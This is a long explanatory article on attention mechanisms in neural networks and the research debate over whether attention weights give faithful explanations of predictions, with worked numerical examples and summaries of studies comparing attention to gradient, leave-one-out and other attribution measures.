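# When attention weights give valid explanations of neural network behaviour

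## Attention weights and the claim that they explain a prediction

Attention is a component of neural networks that merges many vectors into one by taking their weighted average. In a network that processes text, there is usually one vector per word. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and each one sets how much a word's vector counts in the average. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to machine translation, and today's large language models contain dozens of attention layers.

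A program can easily shade each word of a film review by its attention weight, and the resulting heat map appears to show why the network labelled the review negative. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether it does. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different networks and tasks in mind and mean different things by "explain".

### How a network computes the weights

The encoder is the part of the network that comes before attention and turns words into vectors. It produces one vector hᵢ, the hidden state, for each position i in the text. Bahdanau and colleagues used two recurrent networks as their encoder, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. A recurrent network reads word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, so each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, mostly about the words near position i.

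The network then compares every hidden state with a further vector, the query Q, and obtains a score sᵢ for each position. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply the hidden states before the network adds them up:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. If one score is 1 higher than another, its weight is about 2.72 times as large, whatever the two scores are.

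Two scoring formulas are in common use. Bahdanau and colleagues' additive score passes the hidden state and the query through a small neural network, whose matrices W₁ and W₂ and vector v take their values in training:

sᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂Q)

The dot-product score, which Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried as a simpler alternative, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided that sum by the square root of m, the number of entries in each vector:

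sᵢ = (hᵢ · Q) / √m

The division keeps the scores small. If the entries of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the vectors' dot product has variance m, so vectors with many entries tend to produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients, which drive training, very small.

Suppose the text is "a tedious film", the hidden states have four entries each, and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). With invented numbers, the scaled dot-product formula gives:

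| Word | Hidden state | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| tedious | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| film | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Without the division by 2, the weight of "tedious" would have been 0.87. The output is 0.09 times the first vector plus 0.67 times the second plus 0.24 times the third, or about (1.42, 0.82, 0.67, 0.24). A final layer turns this vector into a prediction, such as the probability that the review is positive. The contribution of "tedious", meaning what it adds to the output, depends on its vector as well as its weight. A position with a large weight and a vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

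### Where the query comes from

The example did not say where the query comes from, and much of the later argument depends on that. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) sorts language tasks into three types, and the query has a different source in each.

A single-sequence task has one input text, as when a network classifies a review as positive or negative. There is no second text to compare the words with, so the query is a learned vector that stays the same for every input after training. The term W₂Q in the additive formula is then a constant b, and the score becomes v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + b), where only hᵢ depends on the input. Vashishth and colleagues write the formula this way. In effect, v is then the query, because the network scores each transformed hidden state by its dot product with v.

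A pair-sequence task has two texts. A network for natural language inference, for example, determines whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Its query is the last hidden state of the hypothesis, and the weights fall on the words of the premise. In question answering, the query is the encoded question, and the weights fall on the words of the passage. The same passage can therefore receive quite different weights for "Where is Sandra?" and "Where is John?".

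Translation is a generation task, in which a second network, the decoder, produces the output text word by word. Luong and colleagues use the decoder's current state as the query, while Bahdanau and colleagues use its state just before the new word. Both methods compute a new query and a new set of weights for every output word, so a 20-word sentence with a 22-word translation yields 440 weights. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as grids for English sentences and their French translations. When their system translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words to produce the article "l'", which makes sense, because the choice among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows.

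### One attention layer or a stack of them

Most of the models that researchers tested in 2019 had a recurrent encoder, then a single attention layer, then a small output layer. A sentiment classifier of this kind computes one weight per word.

The transformer, proposed by Vaswani and colleagues, replaces the recurrent encoder with self-attention, in which every position in a sequence supplies a query and receives its own weighted average over the positions of that sequence. Learned matrices derive three vectors from each position: the query, a key that is scored against the queries, and a value that enters the average. (In the single-layer models above, the hidden state serves as both key and value.) Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had 8 heads in each of 6 encoder layers, so for a 20-word sentence the encoder alone computes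 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 weights. Its decoder has six more layers, with self-attention over the words produced so far and cross-attention from the decoder to the encoded source. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same design and lists as one advantage that the weights are computed without sequential processing.

A heat map of these weights would have a much less obvious meaning. A weight in the fifth layer multiplies a vector that four earlier layers have mixed from the whole sentence. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, so information can bypass attention. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes more generally, in a footnote, that the input to an attention module need not be the input to the model. The three task types are also harder to tell apart. When Vashishth and colleagues applied BERT, a pretrained transformer, to pair-sequence tasks,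 they joined the two texts into one sequence and fed the classifier only the vector at one special marker position. Every word of both texts supplies queries in such a model.

### What the claim is

Researchers have treated attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that their plots show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". By 2019 the practice was common enough that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, stated and tested the assumption behind it, that inputs with high attention weights "are responsible for model outputs". Vashishth and colleagues adopted that wording as their definition.

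This is a causal claim, and the arithmetic of the layer does not establish it. Nobody disputes that a weight fixes how much a hidden state counts in the average. The dispute is over two further assumptions. The first is that the hidden state represents the word at its position, although in a recurrent encoder the hidden state at "film" may carry a good deal of information about "tedious". The second is that the prediction depends on that particular average, although a quite different average might have produced the same prediction.

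Current work on language models still measures attention weights but interprets them more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes produce a word that their instructions forbid. In the conditions with most of the failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so the weights did not distinguish failures from successes. The paper cautions that attention weights are "a routing signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

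### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether the claim holds depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it has legal consequences.

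Asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking heat maps would go with the correct answers, even though every heat map would give a false account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a model's reputation for being interpretable by design is a claim that needs evidence, and they give attention as the example.

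Heat maps also rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it. In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other, and it is hard to see how shading the two words could show that. Explanations are also approximations, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which a given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use, rather than simply whether it is faithful. That seems the right question to ask about attention too.

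The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness also determines what counts as evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, hold that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". If the goal is plausibility, a second heat map that fits the same prediction does not refute the first, and only a study with human readers could settle how good the first one is. They accept that a second heat map is a problem for claims of faithfulness, provided the model could have produced it.

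The claim is also ambiguous between explaining one decision and describing what a head does in general. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), uses the usual distinction between local explanations, which account for a particular output, and global ones, which give clues about the behaviour of the model as a whole. It cites work by Clark and colleagues (2019), which found heads in BERT that specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object. This finding is global, but Jain and Wallace tested a local claim. A head may pick out direct objects in thousands of sentences without affecting the output on the sentence at hand.

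### The measures

Testing the claim requires measures of how much a prediction changes, how much two sets of attention weights differ, and how important a word is by some standard other than attention. The definitions below come from Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the first two measures, so many of the numbers in the two papers can be compared.

Total variation distance compares two predictions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible answer:

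TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σ |ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ|

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the probability of "negative" rises by the same amount, and the distance is 0.20.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of attention weights, α and α′, through their average ᾱ:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ ᾱ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when no position gets weight in both. In the worked example, swapping the weights of "a" and "tedious" would nearly reverse the heat map and gives a divergence of 0.25.

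Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings a value near 0. If attention ranks three words "tedious", "film", "a" and another measure ranks them "tedious", "a", "film", the rankings agree on two pairs out of three and tau is 0.33. All pairs count equally, which is a weakness with long texts, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. A film review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDB collection that both papers use, has 15,931 pairs, and many of them may consist of words that hardly matter and whose order is mostly noise.

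Jain and Wallace compare attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance, the more direct measure, is the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after the word is deleted. Gradient importance is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in the input, which is how fast the prediction would change under a very small change to that word. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, so this measure leaves out any effect a word has by shifting the weights. They do not present either measure as ground truth, so a low correlation with attention is a reason to doubt the weights but does not prove them wrong.

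### How the dispute began

Jain and Wallace started the debate in 2019. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should lead to a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the test of the first requirement convincing but objected to the test of the second. They argued that the attention component is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights that an experimenter sets by hand for each input don't belong to any model that exists. Later that year, Vashishth and colleagues pointed out that the evidence against attention as an explanation came mostly from text classification. The query is constant in such single-sequence tasks, and they argued that attention then amounts to a gate, a number computed from the input that scales how much of a signal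 passes through.

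## Theory: when attention does no more than a gate

Vashishth and colleagues argue in Proposition 4.1 of their paper that attention in a text classifier amounts to a gate. They prove this in a few lines of algebra and conclude from it that the weights in single-sequence tasks "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction". The algebra is roughly right, and a slightly different comparison makes it exact, but the conclusion about explanation does not follow from either version.

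### The proposition

A gated unit computes two things from its input, a signal and a gate, and multiplies them. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, used such units to build a language model without recurrence. Vashishth and colleagues write the unit as

h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here X holds one vector per word, f and g are functions with learned parameters, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so each entry of the gate sets the fraction of the corresponding signal that gets through.

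Vashishth and colleagues turn this formula into attention with three substitutions. They let f return its input unchanged, so the signal is the hidden states. They set g(hᵢ) = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + b), which is the additive score with a constant query. Finally, they replace the sigmoid with the softmax. The result at position i is αᵢhᵢ, the hidden state scaled by a number that the network computed from the text.

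The reduction depends on the query being constant, so that only the text can change the weights. Vashishth and colleagues say that it fails for pair-sequence and generation tasks, where the query depends on a second text or the decoder's state. They say it also fails for self-attention, even when the task has one input text, because the network scores the words with respect to a particular word. The proposition therefore applies to the recurrent classifiers of 2019, and to any later model that uses a constant query to average its hidden states, but not to the self-attention in BERT or today's language models.

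### What the reduction leaves out

Replacing the sigmoid with the softmax changes how the weights behave. A sigmoid gate depends on the score at its own position, whereas a softmax weight depends on every score in the text. In the earlier example, "a tedious film", the scores were 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the reviewer had written "a tedious, dull film", that "dull" also scores 2, and that the other scores stay as they were:

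| Word | Score | Sigmoid gate | Softmax weight without "dull" | Softmax weight with "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| tedious | 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| dull | 2 | 0.88 | – | 0.40 |
| film | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The weight of "tedious" falls from 0.67 to 0.40 although nothing about the word has changed. A softmax weight is a share of a fixed total, so comparing the weights of one word across two texts can easily mislead.

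Sigmoid gates can also all approach zero together, but softmax weights can't because they must sum to 1. If all three scores were −10, each sigmoid gate would be about 0.00005, but each softmax weight would be a third. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) mentions this as a known defect and cites a proposal by Miller (2023) to add 1 to the softmax's denominator so that all the weights can approach zero. With standard softmax, a heat map of a text with no relevant words still shows weights that sum to 1.

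The substitution is milder than it looks, though, because a softmax weight is itself a sigmoid of a shifted score:

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ − ln Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the other positions j

For "tedious" in the three-word text, R is 1 + 2.72 = 3.72 and its logarithm is 1.31, so the weight is σ(0.69), or 0.67 as before. Softmax attention is a set of sigmoid gates, and the rest of the text sets each gate's threshold.

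The reduction also leaves out the number of gates. Dauphin and colleagues' unit has a separate gate for every entry of every vector. If each word's vector had four entries, the unit could pass one that records sentiment and block one that records topic. Attention has only one number per position, which scales all four entries together. This makes it a cruder gate, but much easier to draw as a heat map. Attention also adds the vectors up, whereas a gated unit returns one vector per word. The formula h(X) does not include this sum.

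Mongaras and Larson tested how much the softmax's denominator matters. They trained language models of about 300 million parameters, replacing the denominator with either a learned gate or the length of the summed vector. Dividing by the length matched the loss of ordinary softmax attention on three text collections, while the learned gate did slightly worse and its loss spiked during training. Dividing by any positive number leaves the ratio between two words' weights unchanged, so these results suggest that performance depends mostly on the ratios and that the weights need not sum to exactly 1. The results bear on the proposition only indirectly, because it does not cover self-attention models like these.

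### Attention with a constant query as a recurrence

A comparison with recurrent gating, which works through the text word by word, is exact. Let Zₜ be the running sum exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ), and let oₜ be the output that attention would give if the text ended at word t:

oₜ = (exp(s₁)h₁ + … + exp(sₜ)hₜ) / Zₜ

Without its last term, the numerator equals Zₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁. Substituting this gives an update rule that needs only the previous output, the running sum and the new word:

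oₜ = (Zₜ₋₁ / Zₜ) oₜ₋₁ + (exp(sₜ) / Zₜ) hₜ

The two coefficients sum to 1. The first is the share of the old average that is kept, and the second is a gate on the new hidden state. By the identity above, this gate equals the sigmoid σ(sₜ − ln Zₜ₋₁). The gated recurrent unit, a common recurrent network, also mixes its old memory with new content in proportions that sum to 1, but it has one gate per memory entry and computes its gates from the whole memory.

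With three words whose exponentiated scores are 1, 4 and 5, the recurrence runs as follows:

| Word read | Exponentiated score | Running sum | Share of old average kept | Gate on new word | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1.0 | h₁ |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1h₁ + 0.4h₂ + 0.5h₃ |

The softmax gives the same weights directly: 1/10, 4/10 and 5/10. The two methods agree for text of any length because word i enters with the coefficient exp(sᵢ)/Zᵢ, each later step t multiplies that coefficient by Zₜ₋₁/Zₜ, and the intermediate sums cancel to leave exp(sᵢ)/Zₙ.

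A word's final weight is its own gate multiplied by the factors by which later gates shrink it. In the table, the second word's gate is 0.8 and the third word's is 0.5, yet the third word ends up with more weight. A heat map of the raw gates would rank the two words in the wrong order, so an attention map of a recurrent model has to use the multiplied weights, as *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) does. RWKV, one of the models in that paper, comes close to the recurrence above because it contains an exponentially weighted average that has no query and gives older words less weight.

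Several publications give the recurrence, usually as a way to save memory. *Attention as an RNN* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) keeps the numerator and the denominator as two separate running sums, together with the largest score so far. It subtracts that maximum from every score before taking exponentials, which leaves the weights unchanged and prevents overflow. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) uses the same method and notes that the exponential of a score of 89 or more overflows in common number formats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the normalised version, applied to blocks of words, as the idea behind FlashAttention, a method of computing attention without storing the full grid of weights. The computation also doesn't have to go word by word, because the update has the form vₜ = aₜvₜ₋₁ + bₜ, and *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) describes a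 parallel algorithm for all recurrences of that form.

So a network with a constant query can compute its attention layer's output with a fixed-size memory of one vector and a couple of numbers, however long the text is. A recurrent encoder already has a memory and gates, and could in principle deliver the weighted average in its last hidden state. This is a good reason to doubt that attention is functionally necessary in such classifiers, and those that Vashishth and colleagues retrained with uniform attention lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy on average. However, the derivation proves only that suitable gates exist, and experiments are needed to show whether training finds them.

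### When the query arrives

The derivation requires only that the network can compute each word's score while reading that word, so the query need not be constant. For example, if the question "Where is Sandra?" comes before the passage, a recurrent network can score each word of the passage against it and update the running average as it reads.

An early experiment on question answering fits this. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations*, point out that Hermann and colleagues (2015) joined the question and the document into one sequence for their baseline without attention. This improved the baseline a lot, but the network then needed the question in advance, so it could not encode a document once and reuse the encoding for all later questions.

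The recurrence fails when the question comes last. Suppose the network has read three words and stored only 0.1h₁ + 0.4h₂ + 0.5h₃. A question then arrives for which the weights should be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The network cannot compute the second average from the first, because different sets of hidden states can have the same first average but different second averages. If there were only ten possible questions, the network could run ten recurrences in parallel. With no limit on the questions, it must keep every hidden state or find a state that works for all possible questions.

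The pair-sequence models in Vashishth and colleagues' experiments are in this position because separate networks encode the premise and the hypothesis, so the premise encoder's hidden states contain nothing about the query. They also tested a design by Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016) in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the premise encoder's final state. The query then carries information about the premise, but the premise encoder still works without the hypothesis. In translation, too, the encoder finishes the source sentence before the decoder produces its first query.

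This is a better reason for treating the task types differently than the one in the proof. Algebraically, attention in a pair-sequence task is also a hidden state multiplied by a number computed from the input, and that input includes a second text. A gate can depend on two sources. For example, the gates of an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, depend on both the current word and the memory. But a single running average cannot replace attention when the query arrives after the text. The distinction therefore depends on when the query arrives, and the number of texts is only a rough guide to that. In theory, a question-answering network that reads the question first belongs with the sentiment classifiers.

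When a transformer generates text, each new word brings a new query that applies to all the words before it. Feng and colleagues describe this as starting a new recurrence over the whole preceding text, which the model must therefore keep in memory. Their alternative, Aaren, stacks attention layers whose queries are learned constants, so each layer can update a fixed-size memory. They report that it performed comparably to transformers on 38 datasets. On one simulated walking task Aaren scored 110.5 against the transformer's 109.7, and on another 119.7 against 125.5, with wide variation between runs. The datasets covered robot control, event forecasting and time series, so the comparison doesn't show that constant queries would suffice for language.

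### Linear attention

A state that serves all possible queries does exist if the network gives up the exponential. De Brébisson and Vincent drop the softmax and multiply each hidden state by its plain dot product with the query. The sum of these products can then be regrouped so that the query stands outside it:

h₁(h₁ · Q) + … + hₙ(hₙ · Q) = CQ, where C = h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ

Each term hᵢhᵢᵀ is a square table that contains the product of every pair of entries in hᵢ. The matrix C is the sum of these tables, so the network can build it word by word and discard the hidden states. C does not depend on the query, and it stays the same size however long the text is.

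Plain dot products can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) make the scores positive by passing queries and keys through a function φ whose entries are all positive. They then divide each score by the total so that the weights sum to 1. To compute the total, the network keeps a second running sum, u = φ(h₁) + … + φ(hₙ).

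A small example shows that the state stored before the query arrives gives the same output as scoring each word against the query. Take the hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which have no negative entries, so φ can be left out. The state after reading is the matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), plus the vector u = (2, 3). If the query Q is (1, 0), then CQ is (2, 1) and u · Q is 2, and dividing the first by the second gives the output (1, 0.5). Scoring the three words one at a time gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the same output. If the query is (0, 1), the same C and u give (0.33, 1.67), which matches the output from the weights 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

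No finite state of this kind reproduces softmax attention exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the function φ for the exponential would need infinitely many entries. Mongaras and Larson expand the exponential as 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … and show that each power of x corresponds to its own recurrence, with linear attention as the recurrence for the first power. If queries have 64 entries, the state has 64 rows for the first power, 4,096 for the second and 262,144 for the third. In practice, a transformer keeps every position, which is exact but takes more memory as the text grows.

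De Brébisson and Vincent measured how the smaller state affects accuracy on questions about news articles. The articles averaged 750 words and the hidden states had 100 entries, so softmax attention had to store about 75,000 numbers per article and linear attention 10,000. Softmax attention was the most accurate, followed by linear attention and then the model without attention. Adding a sigmoid gate on what enters C brought linear attention closer to softmax attention. That gate depends on the word and its context but not on the question, which the model has not yet read.

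Current models use descendants of this design. *V-CoLA* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the hybrid model Qwen3.5, as linear attention with added operations for writing, erasing and forgetting. Such layers are efficient on long texts, but ordinary attention is still better at exact retrieval, according to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a review by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025). These layers never compute a weight for each word, which is the important change for explanation. They multiply their state by the query to get the output directly. An experimenter who keeps the hidden states can calculate the weights of the basic version afterwards, as in the example.

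### Whether a gate can explain a prediction

Vashishth and colleagues argue that weights in single-sequence tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore do not reflect the model's reasoning. This seems partly right. In one of their examples, the review reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", and "great", "too" and "bad" have the three highest weights. The weights highlight words that bear on sentiment in either direction. Since the query contains nothing about this particular review or its verdict, a reader can't tell from the heat map that "great" counted for the verdict and "bad" against it. In question answering, the query specifies what information is needed, and the weights are relative to that.

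But a constant query can be seen as a test that the network applies to every text, such as whether a word expresses an opinion. Weights that accurately reflect the result of this test are part of the reason for the prediction, though only part of it. Dauphin and colleagues, whose unit the proof relies on, write that gating allows a model "to select which words or features are relevant for predicting the next word". If they are right, calling attention a gate doesn't count against reading it as a selection.

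The arithmetic also supports a causal reading under one condition. Suppose there is no encoder, so that each hidden state depends on its own word alone. Deleting word i then leaves the other scores as they were, the remaining weights all grow by the factor 1/(1 − αᵢ), and the output of the layer moves by exactly

αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (old output − hᵢ)

As the gate on a word closes (αᵢ approaches 0), the effect of deleting that word also approaches 0. In "a tedious film", deleting "tedious" moves the output vector by 1.46, deleting "film" by 0.57 and deleting "a" by 0.20, which matches the words' ranking by attention weight. A constant query helps here because deleting a word cannot change the query.

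A high weight is less conclusive. The formula also contains the difference between the hidden state and the average, which is small when other words have similar hidden states. If "dull" has the same hidden state as "tedious" in the four-word text, deleting either one moves the output by only 0.29, while deleting "film" moves it by 0.35, although "film" has a weight of 0.15 and each adjective has 0.40. This is arguably a flaw in deletion rather than in attention, because the remaining adjective still supplies the same information. Even a large movement of the output matters only if the final layer responds to it.

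The equivalence shows that a recurrence could replace the attention layer by computing the same average, but a model with the layer still passes its signal through the attention weights, so the equivalence doesn't undermine a causal reading of them. The encoder is a more serious threat to that reading. If a recurrent encoder has copied the relevant information about "tedious" into the hidden state at "film", the network could give "tedious" a weight of 0.01 and still base its prediction on that word.

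## Agreement between attention and other measures of importance

If a recurrent encoder moves information away from the word it came from, attention weights should agree poorly with measures of importance computed from the input words. Jain and Wallace found poor agreement in 2019. Critics have since questioned whether those measures are good enough to judge attention against.

### The correlation experiment

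Jain and Wallace trained a separate network for each task. Each had a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM encoder (a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions). For every test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance, and computed Kendall's tau between attention and each of the other two. The table gives average values, with a range where the classes differ:

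| Dataset | Task | Average words | Tau with gradients | Tau with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | Reports of drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 |
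| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | Chronic or acute, from hospital notes | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1, 2, 3 | Questions about simple stories | 8, 67, 421 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 |

A tau of 0.40 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the classification results are near that level. On the hockey and baseball messages, agreement was hardly better than chance, although the network classified them very well. On short texts, agreement also varied widely around the average. The standard deviation on SST was about 0.2, so values of 0.2 and 0.6 were both common.

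The low agreement with gradients is more striking because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so that each word kept the weight shown in the heat map. If θ stands for the weights of the final layer, the gradient of the final score with respect to word t is then

α₁ θ · (∂h₁/∂xₜ) + … + αₙ θ · (∂hₙ/∂xₜ)

If each hidden state depended only on its own word, the sum for a word's gradient would have a single term, the word's attention weight times another factor. Rankings by attention and by gradient would then tend to agree by construction, and agreement was much higher in networks without a recurrent encoder. In a BiLSTM, every hidden state can depend on every word, so the sum also includes the word's influence on the output through other positions. Jain and Wallace suspected for this reason that the encoder lowered agreement.

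### Agreement by type of task

Attention agrees less with other measures of importance, on average, in question answering and inference than in classification. The average tau with gradients is 0.36 over the seven classification datasets and 0.26 over the five others, counting each bAbI task separately. With leave-one-out, the averages are 0.32 and 0.25. Agreement on SNLI is about the same as in classification, while agreement on the question-answering datasets is lower. Vashishth and colleagues hold that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning when the query comes from a second text. If so, agreement should be higher in question answering and inference than in classification.

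This counts against the view that attention tracks importance wherever the model needs it. The network for bAbI 1 answered every question correctly, yet its tau was only 0.23. Some of the other networks were poor at their tasks, which might explain their weak agreement. Their accuracy was 0.64 on CNN, 0.48 on bAbI 2 and 0.62 on bAbI 3.

A better reason to discount a low Kendall's tau is that minor words add noise to it in long texts. Suppose that only 5 words matter in a text of 100, and that both rankings put those 5 at the top in the same order but order the other 95 at random. The rankings agree on the 485 pairs that include an important word and on about half of the other 4,465, so tau is about 0.10, even though a reader would see the same 5 words stand out in both heat maps. In a text of 20 words, tau would be 0.45. A value of 0.20 on news articles of 761 words is therefore compatible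 with good agreement about the words that matter.

Length does not explain the whole pattern, however. The hospital notes are by far the longest texts and have some of the highest values, while the bAbI 1 stories are the shortest. Jain and Wallace also reply that noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Yet those two measures agreed more with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, with SNLI the only exception. The order of the minor words is therefore not pure noise, since two measures partly recover it. This doesn't show that attention misranks the major words, and Jain and Wallace concede that agreement may be strong for the top few words.

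### The diabetes notes

The highest tau in the experiment, 0.47, comes from the diabetes notes of patients without the diagnosis. For patients with the diagnosis, tau was 0.38. Jain and Wallace attribute the better agreement on the diabetes notes and the drug-reaction tweets to a few telling words that determine the positive class. This is a sensible account of how such a network works, but it fits the diabetes correlations badly, because the telling words should appear in the notes of patients with the diagnosis, where agreement was lower.

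The telling words could hardly have affected Kendall's tau anyway, because five of them would appear in only about 9,300 of the roughly 1.7 million word pairs in a 1,858-word note, or 0.5%. In a 20-word tweet, a single word appears in a tenth of the pairs, and on the tweets leave-one-out agreement was higher for the positive class (0.40 against 0.29), as the explanation predicts. On the diabetes notes, the better evidence for the explanation is that scrambling the attention weights changed the positive predictions considerably.

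### Disagreement among the measures themselves

A low correlation with attention means little if the other measures don't agree among themselves. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five newer attribution methods, which assign each input word a share of the responsibility for a prediction:

- LIME masks random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
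- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively to approximate the Shapley value, a word's average effect over all orders in which the words could be added.

They used two sentiment datasets and three pair-sequence datasets, and explained 500 test texts from each. For a BiLSTM, the average tau between attention and the five methods was 0.18. The average between the methods themselves was 0.43, excluding pairs that share an algorithm, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. The average tau between these scores and the five methods was 0.17, and the average between the methods was only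 0.11. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had taus between 0.04 and 0.18.

The objection to Jain and Wallace's test is strong for transformers but much weaker for the BiLSTMs they used. In the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with each other a fair amount more than they agreed with attention, while in DistilBERT attention was no more of an outlier than any other method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar trend on tabular data such as credit records, and suggests that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

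Agreement also depends on the type of task. The BiLSTM's average agreement over all pairs of methods, including attention, fell from 0.42 on sentiment tasks to 0.23 on pair-sequence tasks. For example, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed at 0.50 to 0.65 on sentiment tasks and at 0.21 to 0.33 on pair-sequence tasks. Some of the low agreement that Jain and Wallace found in question answering may therefore be due to the measures they compared with attention. The results from Neely and colleagues don't show whether a real query helps, because their BiLSTM scored the words of each text with a constant query even when there were two texts.

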